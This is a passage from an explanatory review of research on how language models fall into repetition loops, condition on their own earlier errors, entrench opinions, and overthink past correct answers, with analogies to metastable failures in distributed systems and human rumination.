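A model may start repeating itself in meaning before it repeats any exact words. Duan and colleagues sorted each response's sentences into 200 groups according to the model's internal state. Before a statement loop, the model moved back and forth among the same few groups, though the wording still varied. Many of these sentences expressed doubt or announced a new attempt, such as rereading the problem. This pattern gives enough warning to detect loops early, which a later section covers. But two sentences in the same group do not necessarily make the same argument, since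 "Let me try another way" can introduce either a new idea or another attempt at an old one.

The proposed explanation for persistent loops is that models attend most to the very start of the text and to the most recent tokens, so a graph of attention by position is V-shaped. This pattern is normal and usually harmless. But when the recent text consists of repetition, most of the attention goes to earlier copies, which makes another copy more likely. *LoopGuard* (2026) likewise describes loops as a low-entropy state that can sustain itself. The measurements fit this account, but rising attention to repeated text doesn't by itself prove that attention keeps the loop going.

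### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, whereas Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and size. Most of this disagreement disappears if we separate statement loops from number loops and compare models within a family. In the LoopBench results, statement loops become less common with size in both R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3. Number loops show no such trend in R1-Distill-Qwen and become more common with size in Qwen3, so Qwen3's total hardly changes. At a temperature of 0.1, statement loops again become less common from the smallest to the middle size, then level off.

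Training can affect looping more than model size does. An 8B model trained on text from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 looped on 15.4% of LoopBench, compared with 50% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on text from an earlier version. Similarly, Pipis and colleagues found that OpenThinker3-1.5B looped less than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Comparing models from different families can therefore hide the effect of size.

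Duan and colleagues also applied a mild penalty to repeated tokens in the open models, while Pipis and colleagues did not. This may help explain why R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in 49% of its AIME responses in one study and about 17% in the other, at a temperature of 0.1. Duan and colleagues used only 30 AIME problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so their AIME results are too coarse to show a trend with model size.

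*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) provides further evidence that larger models repeat themselves less. It examined only failed attempts at AIME problems and counted those in which the model kept resuming from a point it had already rejected. With greedy decoding, this happened in 83% of failures for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 52% for the 7B version. The smaller model's higher failure rate can't by itself explain the difference, because both percentages exclude successful attempts.

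Larger models in a family therefore seem less prone to statement loops, but there is no good evidence that they are less prone to number loops. Pipis and colleagues conjecture that even a very large model might loop on a hard enough problem.

### Other tasks and newer models

Loop rates depend heavily on the definition of looping. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counted a response as looping if it had repeated headings, many duplicate paragraphs or more than 20 phrases of self-correction. By this standard, Qwen3-8B looped in 56.8% of its attempts at AIME 2025, compared with 3.3% in Duan and colleagues' test. Its looping attempts were correct 25.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the others. After further training by one method, the looping attempts were correct 24.2% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the others. This broad definition probably includes useful checking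 as well as loops that make no progress.

Loops can also stop a model from finishing a task outside mathematics. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), models reasoned about a story and then had to write a review of it under 14 headings. Loops appeared in 3,551 of the 4,007 failures, or 89%, and kept the models from reaching the final report. About 96% of the loops occurred under three headings that involved listing things. In a video example from *AgentVQA* (2026), a model kept writing that a person had placed another triangle next to the circle and the triangle.

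Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 date from 2025, and the 5% rate may not apply to their makers' newer models. Evidence from later in 2026 comes mainly from open models. Chen and Wang found 233 loops in 1,780 outputs from three of these at default settings. That total doesn't show how often the newest of the three, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, looped, and many of the prompts asked for lists, tables or computer-readable records, which tend to cause more loops. Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of such outputs but in none of its ordinary prose.

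### Inference or habit

Duan and colleagues describe a loop as reasoning in which the generated text becomes a logical premise for generating it again. If they are right, looping is a form of self-reinforcing inference. But a model may also keep repeating itself because repeated text usually continues, without drawing any conclusion from it.

Much of the evidence suggests that models repeat themselves out of habit. The sentences Chen and Wang studied were not steps in an argument, yet each copy generally made the next more likely. They note that researchers usually attribute this copying to induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Phi-4-reasoning often looped after it had finished reasoning. In these cases, repetition strengthens the model's prediction of the next word, which is different from strengthening its belief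 in a claim.

Poor reasoning can still start a loop. In the problem about divisibility by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly derived the same false condition. But the repetition did not add support for this conclusion, because each round ended in a contradiction that the model detected.

Later in the same problem, the model got stuck listing sets of three digits that add up to 17. Pipis and colleagues gave its teacher, QwQ-32B, the text up to that point, which already included several repeated lines. Under greedy decoding, QwQ-32B got stuck in the same loop in all five attempts, although it had easily escaped the earlier contradiction. This is only one example, but it suggests that weak reasoning can lead a model into a loop and that repeated text can then trap even a stronger model.

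To test whether a model is repeating an inference or only copying words, an experimenter could replace each repeated passage with a paraphrase and let the model continue. The loop should usually break if the model was only copying words, but a model stuck on an idea should return to it in new words. To show that the inference reinforced itself, the experimenter would also have to find that the model became more confident in the idea each time. A model can also hold on to a wrong conclusion without repeating it, as the next section explains.

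## How a model's errors lead to further errors

A model's earlier mistakes stay in its context window and can make later mistakes more likely, even if the model never repeats itself word for word. This tendency is called self-conditioning.

### Constant and rising error rates

Long tasks often go wrong even without self-conditioning. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error on each step, and the errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error (0.99<sup>100</sup>). In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how many steps a model can complete with a given chance of success. At a 1% error rate, it has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error (ln 0.5/ln 0.99). Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises this to about 690 steps.

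Under self-conditioning, the error rate itself rises. Suppose it starts at 1% and goes up by one percentage point for every error in view:

| Steps completed | Average errors, constant rate | Average errors, rising rate | Average rising rate at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.7% |
| 200 | 2 | 6.3 | 7.3% |
| 300 | 3 | 18.8 | 19.8% |

The chance of 100 perfect steps is still 37%, because the error rate doesn't change until the first error. Counting perfect runs can't reveal self-conditioning, so an experimenter has to measure accuracy on individual steps late in the task.

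A model can also carry an old error forward without making a new one. If its running total is 10 too high and it adds the next number correctly, the new total is 10 too high as well. Sinha and colleagues count that step as correct because they check only whether the model updated its previous total properly.

### Adding up numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the user gives one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

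The first experiment used seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with reasoning switched off. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% a turn to produce that result. The models were nearly perfect when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers, so the difficulty seems to lie in keeping a total while doing both.

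Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on. This could be due to the growing length of the conversation or to the model's earlier errors. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier reply was correct, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, which suggests that length alone has an effect. Accuracy fell further as they raised the share of wrong replies, even though the conversation stayed the same length.

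Larger models were much more accurate on long tasks, but they were still vulnerable to errors in the history. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy dropped as the history became less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after many wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. The same ability to continue a pattern lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and larger models are better at it.

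If this explanation is right, self-conditioning is closer to the tendency to copy that causes repetition loops than to double counting. A wrong total on turn 20 is not evidence for any particular total on turn 21. The model seems to pick up how accurate the earlier replies tend to be, rather than becoming more confident of a claim. The experiment shows that errors in the context cause further errors, but it doesn't test this explanation directly.

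### Why reasoning helped

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of the share of earlier replies that were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Further training that rewarded correct results may have made these models less likely to follow the pattern of the preceding text. The software also removed the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so less earlier text could influence each new turn. In the chains of thought that Sinha and colleagues read, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

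Writing out the steps was not enough by itself. Gemma 3 models that received an instruction to think step by step still self-conditioned. These models stopped reasoning if their earlier reasoning disappeared from the conversation, so the experimenters had to leave it in, errors included. The comparison therefore can't settle whether the extra training or the missing reasoning protected Qwen3. (Shortening the history also helped models that did not reason, a remedy that a later section covers.)

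### Which part of a long task fails

A falling score on a long task doesn't reveal what the model has lost track of. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a 400-step bookkeeping task and scored its parts separately. Each message contained a short code, two numbers and a random string. The model had to do three things, with reasoning switched off and its own replies left in the conversation:

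- recognise a duplicate, meaning a code it had already seen, up to 300 steps earlier;
- process the current record, by copying the code in capitals and adding the two numbers;
- keep a count of the records so far.

Late in the task, the model got worse at recognizing duplicates. The chance of a first error rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards. The model missed 20 of 80 codes that it had last seen 150 steps earlier, but it did no worse than before on codes from 5 or 40 steps back. It also reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 chances before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards. How well it processed the current record did not clearly change. It never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps, and a repeat on a second computer gave the same result.

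Earlier errors don't seem to explain all of this decline. When Serval looked only at steps where the model had made no previous error of any kind, mistakes about duplicates still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, although five errors are too few to be conclusive.

The pattern changed when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each message. The count then failed in all 20 runs, and on one computer 63% of all replies contained a wrong count. The error rate for processing the current record was 0.58%, compared with 0.77% without the added text, a difference that could be due to chance. The count also failed when Serval used blocks that repeated the rules or listed the codes already seen. Text that a designer adds to help a model with one part of a task can therefore cause errors in another.

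A further test shows that the count was fragile because the model kept counting from a wrong number once it appeared in its own replies. At about step 100, Serval raised the count in one of those replies by 10. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the false number 16 to 20 steps later. When Serval put the correct count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. These reminders also helped when the model was given irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone, in 19 when neutral words of the same length accompanied it, and in none when the correct count did. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable, and in 5 of 15 runs the count was never right again.

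This persistence differs from self-conditioning because, after Serval planted the false count, the model kept adding one to its previous number and so made no new errors by Sinha and colleagues' measure. It had no other source for the number. The running total in Sinha and colleagues' task failed much sooner than Serval's count, probably because adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding it. Serval's main results come from one small model on one artificial task, and the count was less robust in an even smaller model, failing in 14 of 20 runs without any added text.

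### Failed attempts left in view

A model keeping a running total can ignore its old answers and recompute the total from the user's words. People who ask a model to fix a bug or improve a proof usually want it to look at the last attempt, which makes the old errors harder to ignore.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in a conversation, either as the model's own earlier replies or as a user's suggestion, then asked for the solution again without hinting that the answer was wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse on problems about shapes and 40% worse on programming. Performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Wrong answers that the models were unlikely to produce themselves also lowered performance, so the decline can't be explained only by models repeating mistakes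 they would have made anyway.

Reasoning models are vulnerable to this as well. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave eleven of them one or two failed solutions to a problem, with instructions to check each before writing a new one. These are some of the scores on 13 of the harder problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics contest:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
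|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The weaker models' scores fell sharply. Each of the 13 problems is worth 7.7 points, so the small drops for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro mean little by themselves. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that good open models solve only sometimes, so the losses on easier work may be smaller.

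Most of the drafts came from other models, but in one test GPT-OSS-20B received its own. After its first attempt at a problem, it was given its latest solution as the draft for each new attempt, and its accuracy gradually declined. When it instead made each attempt without seeing the earlier ones, the most common answer became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Cheng and colleagues compared solutions by counting the changes needed to turn one expression into another. After seeing a wrong draft, a model wrote new solutions rather than just copying it, but these were closer to the draft in structure than the solutions it wrote from scratch.

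A warning that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. Cheng and colleagues also looked at cases where the model itself had correctly judged the draft wrong. In these cases, two Nemotron models did about as well as they did without a draft, or better, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct artificial errors in their reasoning, and also found that the models often repeated their own mistakes even after catching them.

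Reasoning protected the Qwen3 models when they kept running totals, probably because it let them work without their old answers. Cheng and colleagues' result limits how far we can generalize from this success, because reasoning offers less protection when a task requires a model to study the old answer first.

An error in a model's reasoning does not always lead to a wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that altered one step in a correct chain of thought and made the model continue from there. In 45% of cases the model reached the right answer without correcting the error, in 27% it corrected the error, and in 28% it ended with a wrong answer. The model had already answered all of these questions correctly, so it may have known the answers regardless of the altered step. Under a simpler set of scoring rules, the share of wrong answers was 43%.

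### Defending an early answer

An early false answer can also lead a model to make false claims to support it. In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues called this hallucination snowballing. Suppose a model answers "No" when asked whether 97 is prime, and then has to explain why. No true explanation exists, but "because 97 is 7 × 14" is a plausible continuation of the text, even though 7 × 14 is 98. If the same model gets 7 × 14 right in a new conversation, then its first answer caused the second error, rather than ignorance of the product.

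In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested how an earlier answer influences a later one in 22 open models, with reasoning switched off. He asked each model a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and supplied either "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply. He then asked a second question on the same topic and measured how much the log-odds of "Yes" differed between the two versions. Because the versions differed only in the supplied token, that token must have caused any difference in the log-odds.

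Supplying "Yes" as the answer to one question made the model sometimes more likely and sometimes less likely to answer "Yes" to the next. The decrease is not necessarily inconsistent, since a person who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. Armstrong found that removing one pattern from the model's internal state eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model. But models responded to the pattern differently, and in one of them, changing the opening instructions reversed the response.

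A reply that the experimenter chose is not evidence about chess, so a model trying to give the right answer should ignore it. In the main version of the experiment, however, the model was playing a randomly chosen adult in an opinion survey. In that role, the first answer carries information about which adult the model is playing, and the model can reasonably take it into account in later answers. The experiment therefore shows that a model's own answers influence what follows, but not that this influence is always an error or always entrenches the first opinion.

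### Does more reasoning entrench an opinion?

A good reasoner should not expect new evidence to move its opinion in either direction on average. The prospector who starts at 50% has a 40% chance of a positive survey, which would raise his belief to 75%, and a 60% chance of a negative one, which would lower it to 33.3%. His average belief afterwards is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33.3% = 50%, which is where he started. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If people tend to move further towards the side they already favour after thinking about a claim, something besides evidence is affecting their beliefs.

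He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test for language models. They recorded a model's belief before and after a step of reasoning, as a probability, for many questions. They then fitted a line that predicts the change in belief from the starting belief:

change = *M* × starting belief + constant.

The slope, *M*, is zero for an ideal reasoner and positive if the model becomes entrenched. With a slope of 0.1, two starting beliefs of 30% and 80% end up 55 points apart on average instead of 50. The effect can build up over several steps, because each score applies to a single step of reasoning. If the slope stayed at 0.1 for five steps, a gap of 20 points would grow to about 32.

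The study covered six models, three sets of instructions and three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, disputed opinions from an online forum, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. It averaged 0.10 for disputed opinions, 0.09 for papers and 0.04 for forecasts. Asking the models to think critically barely lowered the slope, which averaged 0.072 over all the tests, compared with 0.075 when they had no special instruction.

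In another version, two copies of a model debated the question, but this did not reliably prevent entrenchment. For forecasts, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, and none was clearly different from zero. For papers, all 18 slopes were positive.

Entrenchment correlated with worse forecasts, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. With chain-of-thought reasoning, models with a slope near zero scored slightly better than 0.25, while those with a slope of about 0.04 scored worse. The correlation is across models and instructions, so a weakness that causes both entrenchment and poor forecasts could also explain it.

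The test depends on how accurately GPT-4o can estimate a model's belief from its text. GPT-4o read each step of reasoning and assigned a probability, and two human judges broadly agreed with its estimates, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. Random errors in estimating the starting belief would tend to push the slope below zero, so they can't explain the positive results. However, a systematic difference between the confidence a model expresses and the confidence it has could explain them. If a model's confidence in its answer is high from the start, but its wording is cautious at first and firmer later, GPT-4o will record a rise in confidence that didn't happen.

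Even a genuine positive slope does not show that a model counts its first opinion as evidence. The model may instead look mainly for arguments on one side, as a person with confirmation bias does. The study by He and colleagues did not systematically cover models with extensive training in reasoning. It included only one, DeepSeek R1, whose slope was positive in all nine chain-of-thought tests. All six models it tested date from 2025 or earlier.

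### False notes in an agent's memory

A language model acting as an agent, using tools or moving through a simulated world, often keeps notes on what it has done, and a false note can mislead it long afterwards. Sinha and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent wrote a memory entry that left out important details, and according to the person who annotated the run, this "set a precedent for all subsequent memory outputs to ignore key details". The missing details included which objects the agent had visited, what it had done there and what it had observed. Without them, an agent can't tell which places it has already searched. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, another agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it had no chance of finding the product.

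Sinha and colleagues searched a published collection of annotated failures for runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 48% of the failed runs in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants. These estimates depend on the annotators' opinions of what went wrong, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that whether a step was correct is often a matter of judgement.

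Such cases show that the problem can arise outside artificial arithmetic, and they suggest how a false note might lead to further errors. But they can't show that the note caused the failure, because an agent that is poor at searching a shop will search badly repeatedly even if it never sees its earlier attempts. To test this, an experimenter could copy the run, correct the false note and let the agent continue, much as Serval did with the count. If the agent then succeeded more often than with the false note, the note was at least part of the cause.

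## Failures that persist after their cause has gone

A false note can mislead an agent long after the mistake that produced it. Overload can also outlast its cause if the agent responds in a way that creates more work. Engineers call this a metastable failure, one that a feedback loop sustains after its trigger has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), by Nathan Bronson and colleagues, proposed a common framework for incidents that engineers had previously called retry storms, death spirals or persistent congestion.

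### How a retry storm outlives its trigger

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. A server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Other work on the same computer then cuts the server's capacity to 600. Answers come late, so the programs waiting for them send their requests again, which doubles the load to 1,400. When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400 because the server is still overloaded and the programs keep retrying.

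Suppose that clients retry after waiting one second:

| Stage | Requests per second | Capacity | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 700 | 1,000 | none |
| Interference begins | 700 | 600 | grows by 100 a second |
| Clients retry | 1,400 | 600 | grows by 800 a second |
| Interference ends | 1,400 | 1,000 | grows by 400 a second |

The backlog takes six seconds to reach 600 requests, which is one second's work at the reduced capacity. If the interference ends before then, nobody retries and the backlog clears within two seconds. If it lasts much longer, the server does not recover. It still completes 1,000 requests a second, but almost every answer arrives after the client has given up.

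A server is safe from this if its normal load stays below a limit, which is its capacity divided by the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the work. Here the limit is 1,000/2 = 500. At a load of 700, the server runs well until something disturbs it, a condition that engineers call vulnerable. To end the storm by reducing traffic, operators must then cut new requests below 500, even though the server handled 700 easily before. The limit falls to 333 if clients may retry twice, because the work can triple, and no load is safe if they may retry indefinitely.

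Operators often run systems in a vulnerable state because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90% of requests, lets the system serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. Requests then time out before their answers can refill the cache, so it stays empty.

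Whether a system recovers from overload can depend on a setting that looks harmless, such as the maximum length of its queue. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Clients gave up after 5 seconds and retried up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, the server recovered if its queue could hold 35 requests but not if it could hold 150. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, but a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, so every answer arrives after the client has given up.

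### An outage at Amazon

In October 2025, Amazon's cloud computing service, AWS, had a failure that outlasted its cause. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a fault in the address records of one of its databases began at 11:48 PM, and engineers had restored the records by 2:25 AM. A separate program used that database to keep a lease on each physical server that runs customers' machines. A lease expires unless the program renews it, and many had expired before the repair. The program then tried to replace so many at once that its attempts timed out and went back in the queue.

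The program made no progress until engineers limited incoming work and began restarting its computers at 4:14 AM. It had replaced all the leases by 5:28 AM, three hours after the original fault had gone. The rental service did not fully recover until 1:50 PM, partly because another program had to clear a backlog of network updates. A backlog that shrinks by itself can lengthen an outage, but it is not a metastable failure.

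### What the 2022 survey found

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures. They added one at Twitter, where some of them worked, which made 22 failures at 11 organisations. Among the public cases:

- About 45% of triggers were engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration, or hidden bugs.
- About 35% of incidents involved a sudden rise in load, and 45% had more than one trigger.
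- Retries sustained more than half of the incidents.
- The most common duration was 4 to 10 hours, and the longest was just over three days.

They also attribute at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade to metastable failures. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

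These figures come from a selection of serious incidents, so they can't be used to estimate how often metastable failures happen. Companies rarely publish reports on short or minor failures. Many of the reports gave few details, so Huang and colleagues had to use judgement and marked some cases as only plausible. They also treated heavy load shedding as a sign of metastability when choosing cases, so the finding that operators shed load in over 55% of them is less informative. The shortest incident, which lasted about ten minutes, ended by itself when its trigger went away, so it was not a metastable failure by their own definition.

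The Twitter case is the most detailed, and it did not depend on retries. During a test with unusually heavy traffic, requests piled up in memory. The software then spent more time on garbage collection, which finds and frees memory that programs no longer need. This slowed the requests, so more of them piled up. Huang and colleagues report that operators cut the load below its pre-test level, but the queue was still more than 50% longer than it had been and the success rate kept falling. The service recovered only after the operators restarted it.

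### Persistent failures without overload

The survey defines a metastable failure as a lasting overload. In *Modeling Metastability*, Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025) argue that this definition is too narrow, because they have seen other kinds in large data centres. Some systems, for example, oscillate instead of slowing down. An engineer who looks only for rises in load and drops in capacity would miss these failures.

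Their definition of metastability compares two copies of a system. One starts fresh, and the other starts in the state left by a brief disturbance. Both then receive the same inputs. The disturbed state is metastable if, for some sequence of inputs, the two copies' outputs keep differing forever. It is strongly metastable if no further sequence of inputs can undo the effect.

In one model, a server completes three requests per round and its queue holds ten. Requests begin to time out when more than four are waiting, and clients can send up to three copies per round. After a burst of ten requests, the server completes three each round but receives three copies, so the queue never empties, even if nobody sends a new request.

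Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that every metastable state in their model requires a feedback cycle. Without one, the output depends only on a fixed number of recent inputs, so the two copies must soon behave alike. But a feedback cycle doesn't always produce a metastable state. An ordinary queue has a cycle, since the number waiting now depends on the number waiting before, yet it recovers from any burst if the load stays below capacity.

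The wider definition also has a weakness, because it doesn't require the lasting change to be harmful. In another of the paper's examples, an input of exactly three raises later outputs by one until an input of exactly five restores them. Someone still has to decide whether the raised outputs count as a failure.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to parts that each stabilize themselves after a shock but disturb one another in the process. At a gaming company with hundreds of millions of users, this made the number of active servers oscillate. They also argue that in a retry storm the server spends much of its time on copies of requests it has already answered, so the order in which it handles requests matters as well as their number.

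The general pattern is older than these papers. Brooker (2021) welcomed the 2021 framework in a blog post but complained that the framework overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

### Three links in the loop

A mind or a language model might fail in the same way as a server if three things are true:

- Overload makes the agent rely more on its expectations or its recent output.
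- That reliance creates more work or hides information that would correct the agent.
- The added work prolongs the overload.

Each of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs:

| Link | Retry storms | Worry and rumination | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload leads to repetition | measured | measured for a simple task, not for worries | measured for hard problems, not for full contexts |
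| Repetition adds work or hides correction | measured | added worry measured in one experiment | measured |
| Added work prolongs the overload | measured | hypothesis | analogy |

### Worry and rumination

Rumination is passive, repetitive thinking about past events, without any attempt to change the situation. Worry is similar but concerns the future. *The effects of affect* cites research linking a tendency to ruminate with the onset and persistence of depression. Like a retry storm, rumination can outlast its trigger. *Efficacy of a smartphone-based intervention* explains that people who keep thinking about work during a holiday still have the stresses of work in mind, even though those stresses are absent.

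Psychologists have proposed a loop that could explain why some failures persist after their cause has gone. Working memory is the small store in which people hold and use information for their current task. They need it to push a thought aside and turn to something else. If repetitive thought fills working memory, it may leave too little for the person to stop the thought.

Leigh and Hirsch (2011), in *Worry in imagery and verbal form*, tested whether worry takes up working memory. They asked 24 people who worried a lot and 24 who worried little to press a key about once a second, as randomly as they could. Keeping the rhythm random takes constant attention, and people whose working memory is busy fall back on regular patterns. The participants did the task once while worrying in words and once while worrying in mental images.

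The high worriers' rhythm was more repetitive when they worried in words than in images, while the low worriers' rhythm hardly changed. The two groups had done equally well when pressing the keys was their only task. The effect was modest, with average repetitiveness across both groups rising from 27.4 to 30.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Leigh and Hirsch left out 23 people who could not keep to words or images as instructed, so the result may not apply to everyone.

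This supports the idea that a loaded mind repeats itself, but the repetition was in key presses, so it doesn't show that a loaded mind also repeats its worries. In an earlier experiment that Leigh and Hirsch describe, students found it harder to worry while producing random letters. Three less demanding or less verbal tasks did not interfere. Adding a demanding verbal task can therefore interrupt worry, whereas adding requests only makes a retry storm worse.

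The idea that overload makes people lean on their expectations has even less support. In the fisher task, people with poorer working memory gave *less* weight to the prior expectation. However, they had only just learned that expectation, and one built up over a lifetime may take much less effort to use.

There is better evidence that worry produces more worry. In *Engaging in imagery versus verbal processing of worry*, Stokes and Hirsch (2010) had high worriers worry for five minutes in words or in images. Unwanted negative thoughts became more frequent after worrying in words and less frequent after worrying in images. *Delineating the Role of Negative Verbal Thinking in Promoting Worry* cautions that the words themselves may not be the cause, because thinking in words may also make a threat seem greater.

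Leigh and Hirsch hypothesize that people keep worrying because they have too little working memory left to stop, but they did not measure this. One way to test it is to improve people's working memory and see whether they ruminate less. In *Working memory updating training reduces state repetitive negative thinking*, Roberts, Mostazir and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 124 healthy young people to 20 sessions of training that grew harder as they improved, or to a version that did not. They report less repetitive negative thinking after training and describe the result as a proof of concept.

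Other findings are less favourable to the idea of a loop. *Cognitive impairment and factors influencing depression in adolescents* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) in which people who ruminated more had poorer mental control but not poorer working memory. This control included the ability to switch between tasks, so the loop may involve task switching rather than working memory. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. According to *Multiple paths to rumination within a network analytical framework*, some researchers think that rumination impairs thinking, and others that impaired thinking makes people more prone to ruminate, but a loop would require both.

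Fawcett, Benoit and colleagues (2015), in *The origins of repetitive thought in rumination*, note that ruminators often say they ruminate on purpose because they think it helps. Some of them may therefore not be stuck, and could look as if they had poor control over their memories simply because they keep choosing to go back to them.

### Reasoning past the right answer

A reasoning model adds to its own work with every line of its chain of thought. Overthinking, or reasoning for longer than a problem needs, often only wastes time. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where it led a model that had already reached the right answer to finish with a wrong one. They cut each chain of thought after every line and made the model answer immediately, to see when it could first answer correctly and whether it later went wrong.

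They mainly tested models that reason about images. These are the scores on MMStar, a set of questions about pictures:

| Model | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM | 62.3% | 64.4% | 71.5% |
| MM-Eureka | 60.3% | 64.0% | 71.6% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 64.1% | 65.6% | 76.7% |
| VL-Rethinker | 62.7% | 63.0% | 76.7% |
| R1-VL | 54.5% | 58.5% | 70.8% |

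Full reasoning improved these scores by 0.3 to 4 points, but the models reached the right answer and then abandoned it on 7% to 14% of the questions. Text-only reasoning models had the same problem on mathematics and science questions.

The last column does not show what a real system could achieve, because stopping at the right moment requires knowing the right answer. The method also gives a model many chances to be right by luck. A model that guesses at random each time, after each of ten lines on a question with four options, will guess right at some point but finish wrong about 69% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most when there are few options, yet models lost the right answer more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). This is good evidence against pure guessing, although the open questions may have been harder.

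Overload probably does not explain most of these losses. The chains of thought averaged about 4 to 46 lines, depending on the model and the test, far too short to fill a context window. Caldarella and colleagues examined 4,842 of the failures and found that most came from faulty logic or a new misreading of the picture.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy typically rises with the length of a model's chain of thought up to a peak, then falls. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked answers that changed during reasoning and found that overthinking set in at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. According to *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), output past the peak becomes less accurate, unstable and repetitive.

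The survey adds that wrong answers often come with longer chains of thought than right ones. This could simply be because hard problems cause both. Budget forcing helps test whether longer reasoning itself causes errors. When a model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaces it with the word "Wait", so an experimenter can lengthen the reasoning without changing the problem. *Thinking Long, but Short* also describes a 2025 comparison by Zeng and colleagues, which found that the extra length in longer solutions came mainly from models repeatedly revising their work. Revising an answer that is already right has little benefit and may make it wrong.

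### Long reasoning and loops

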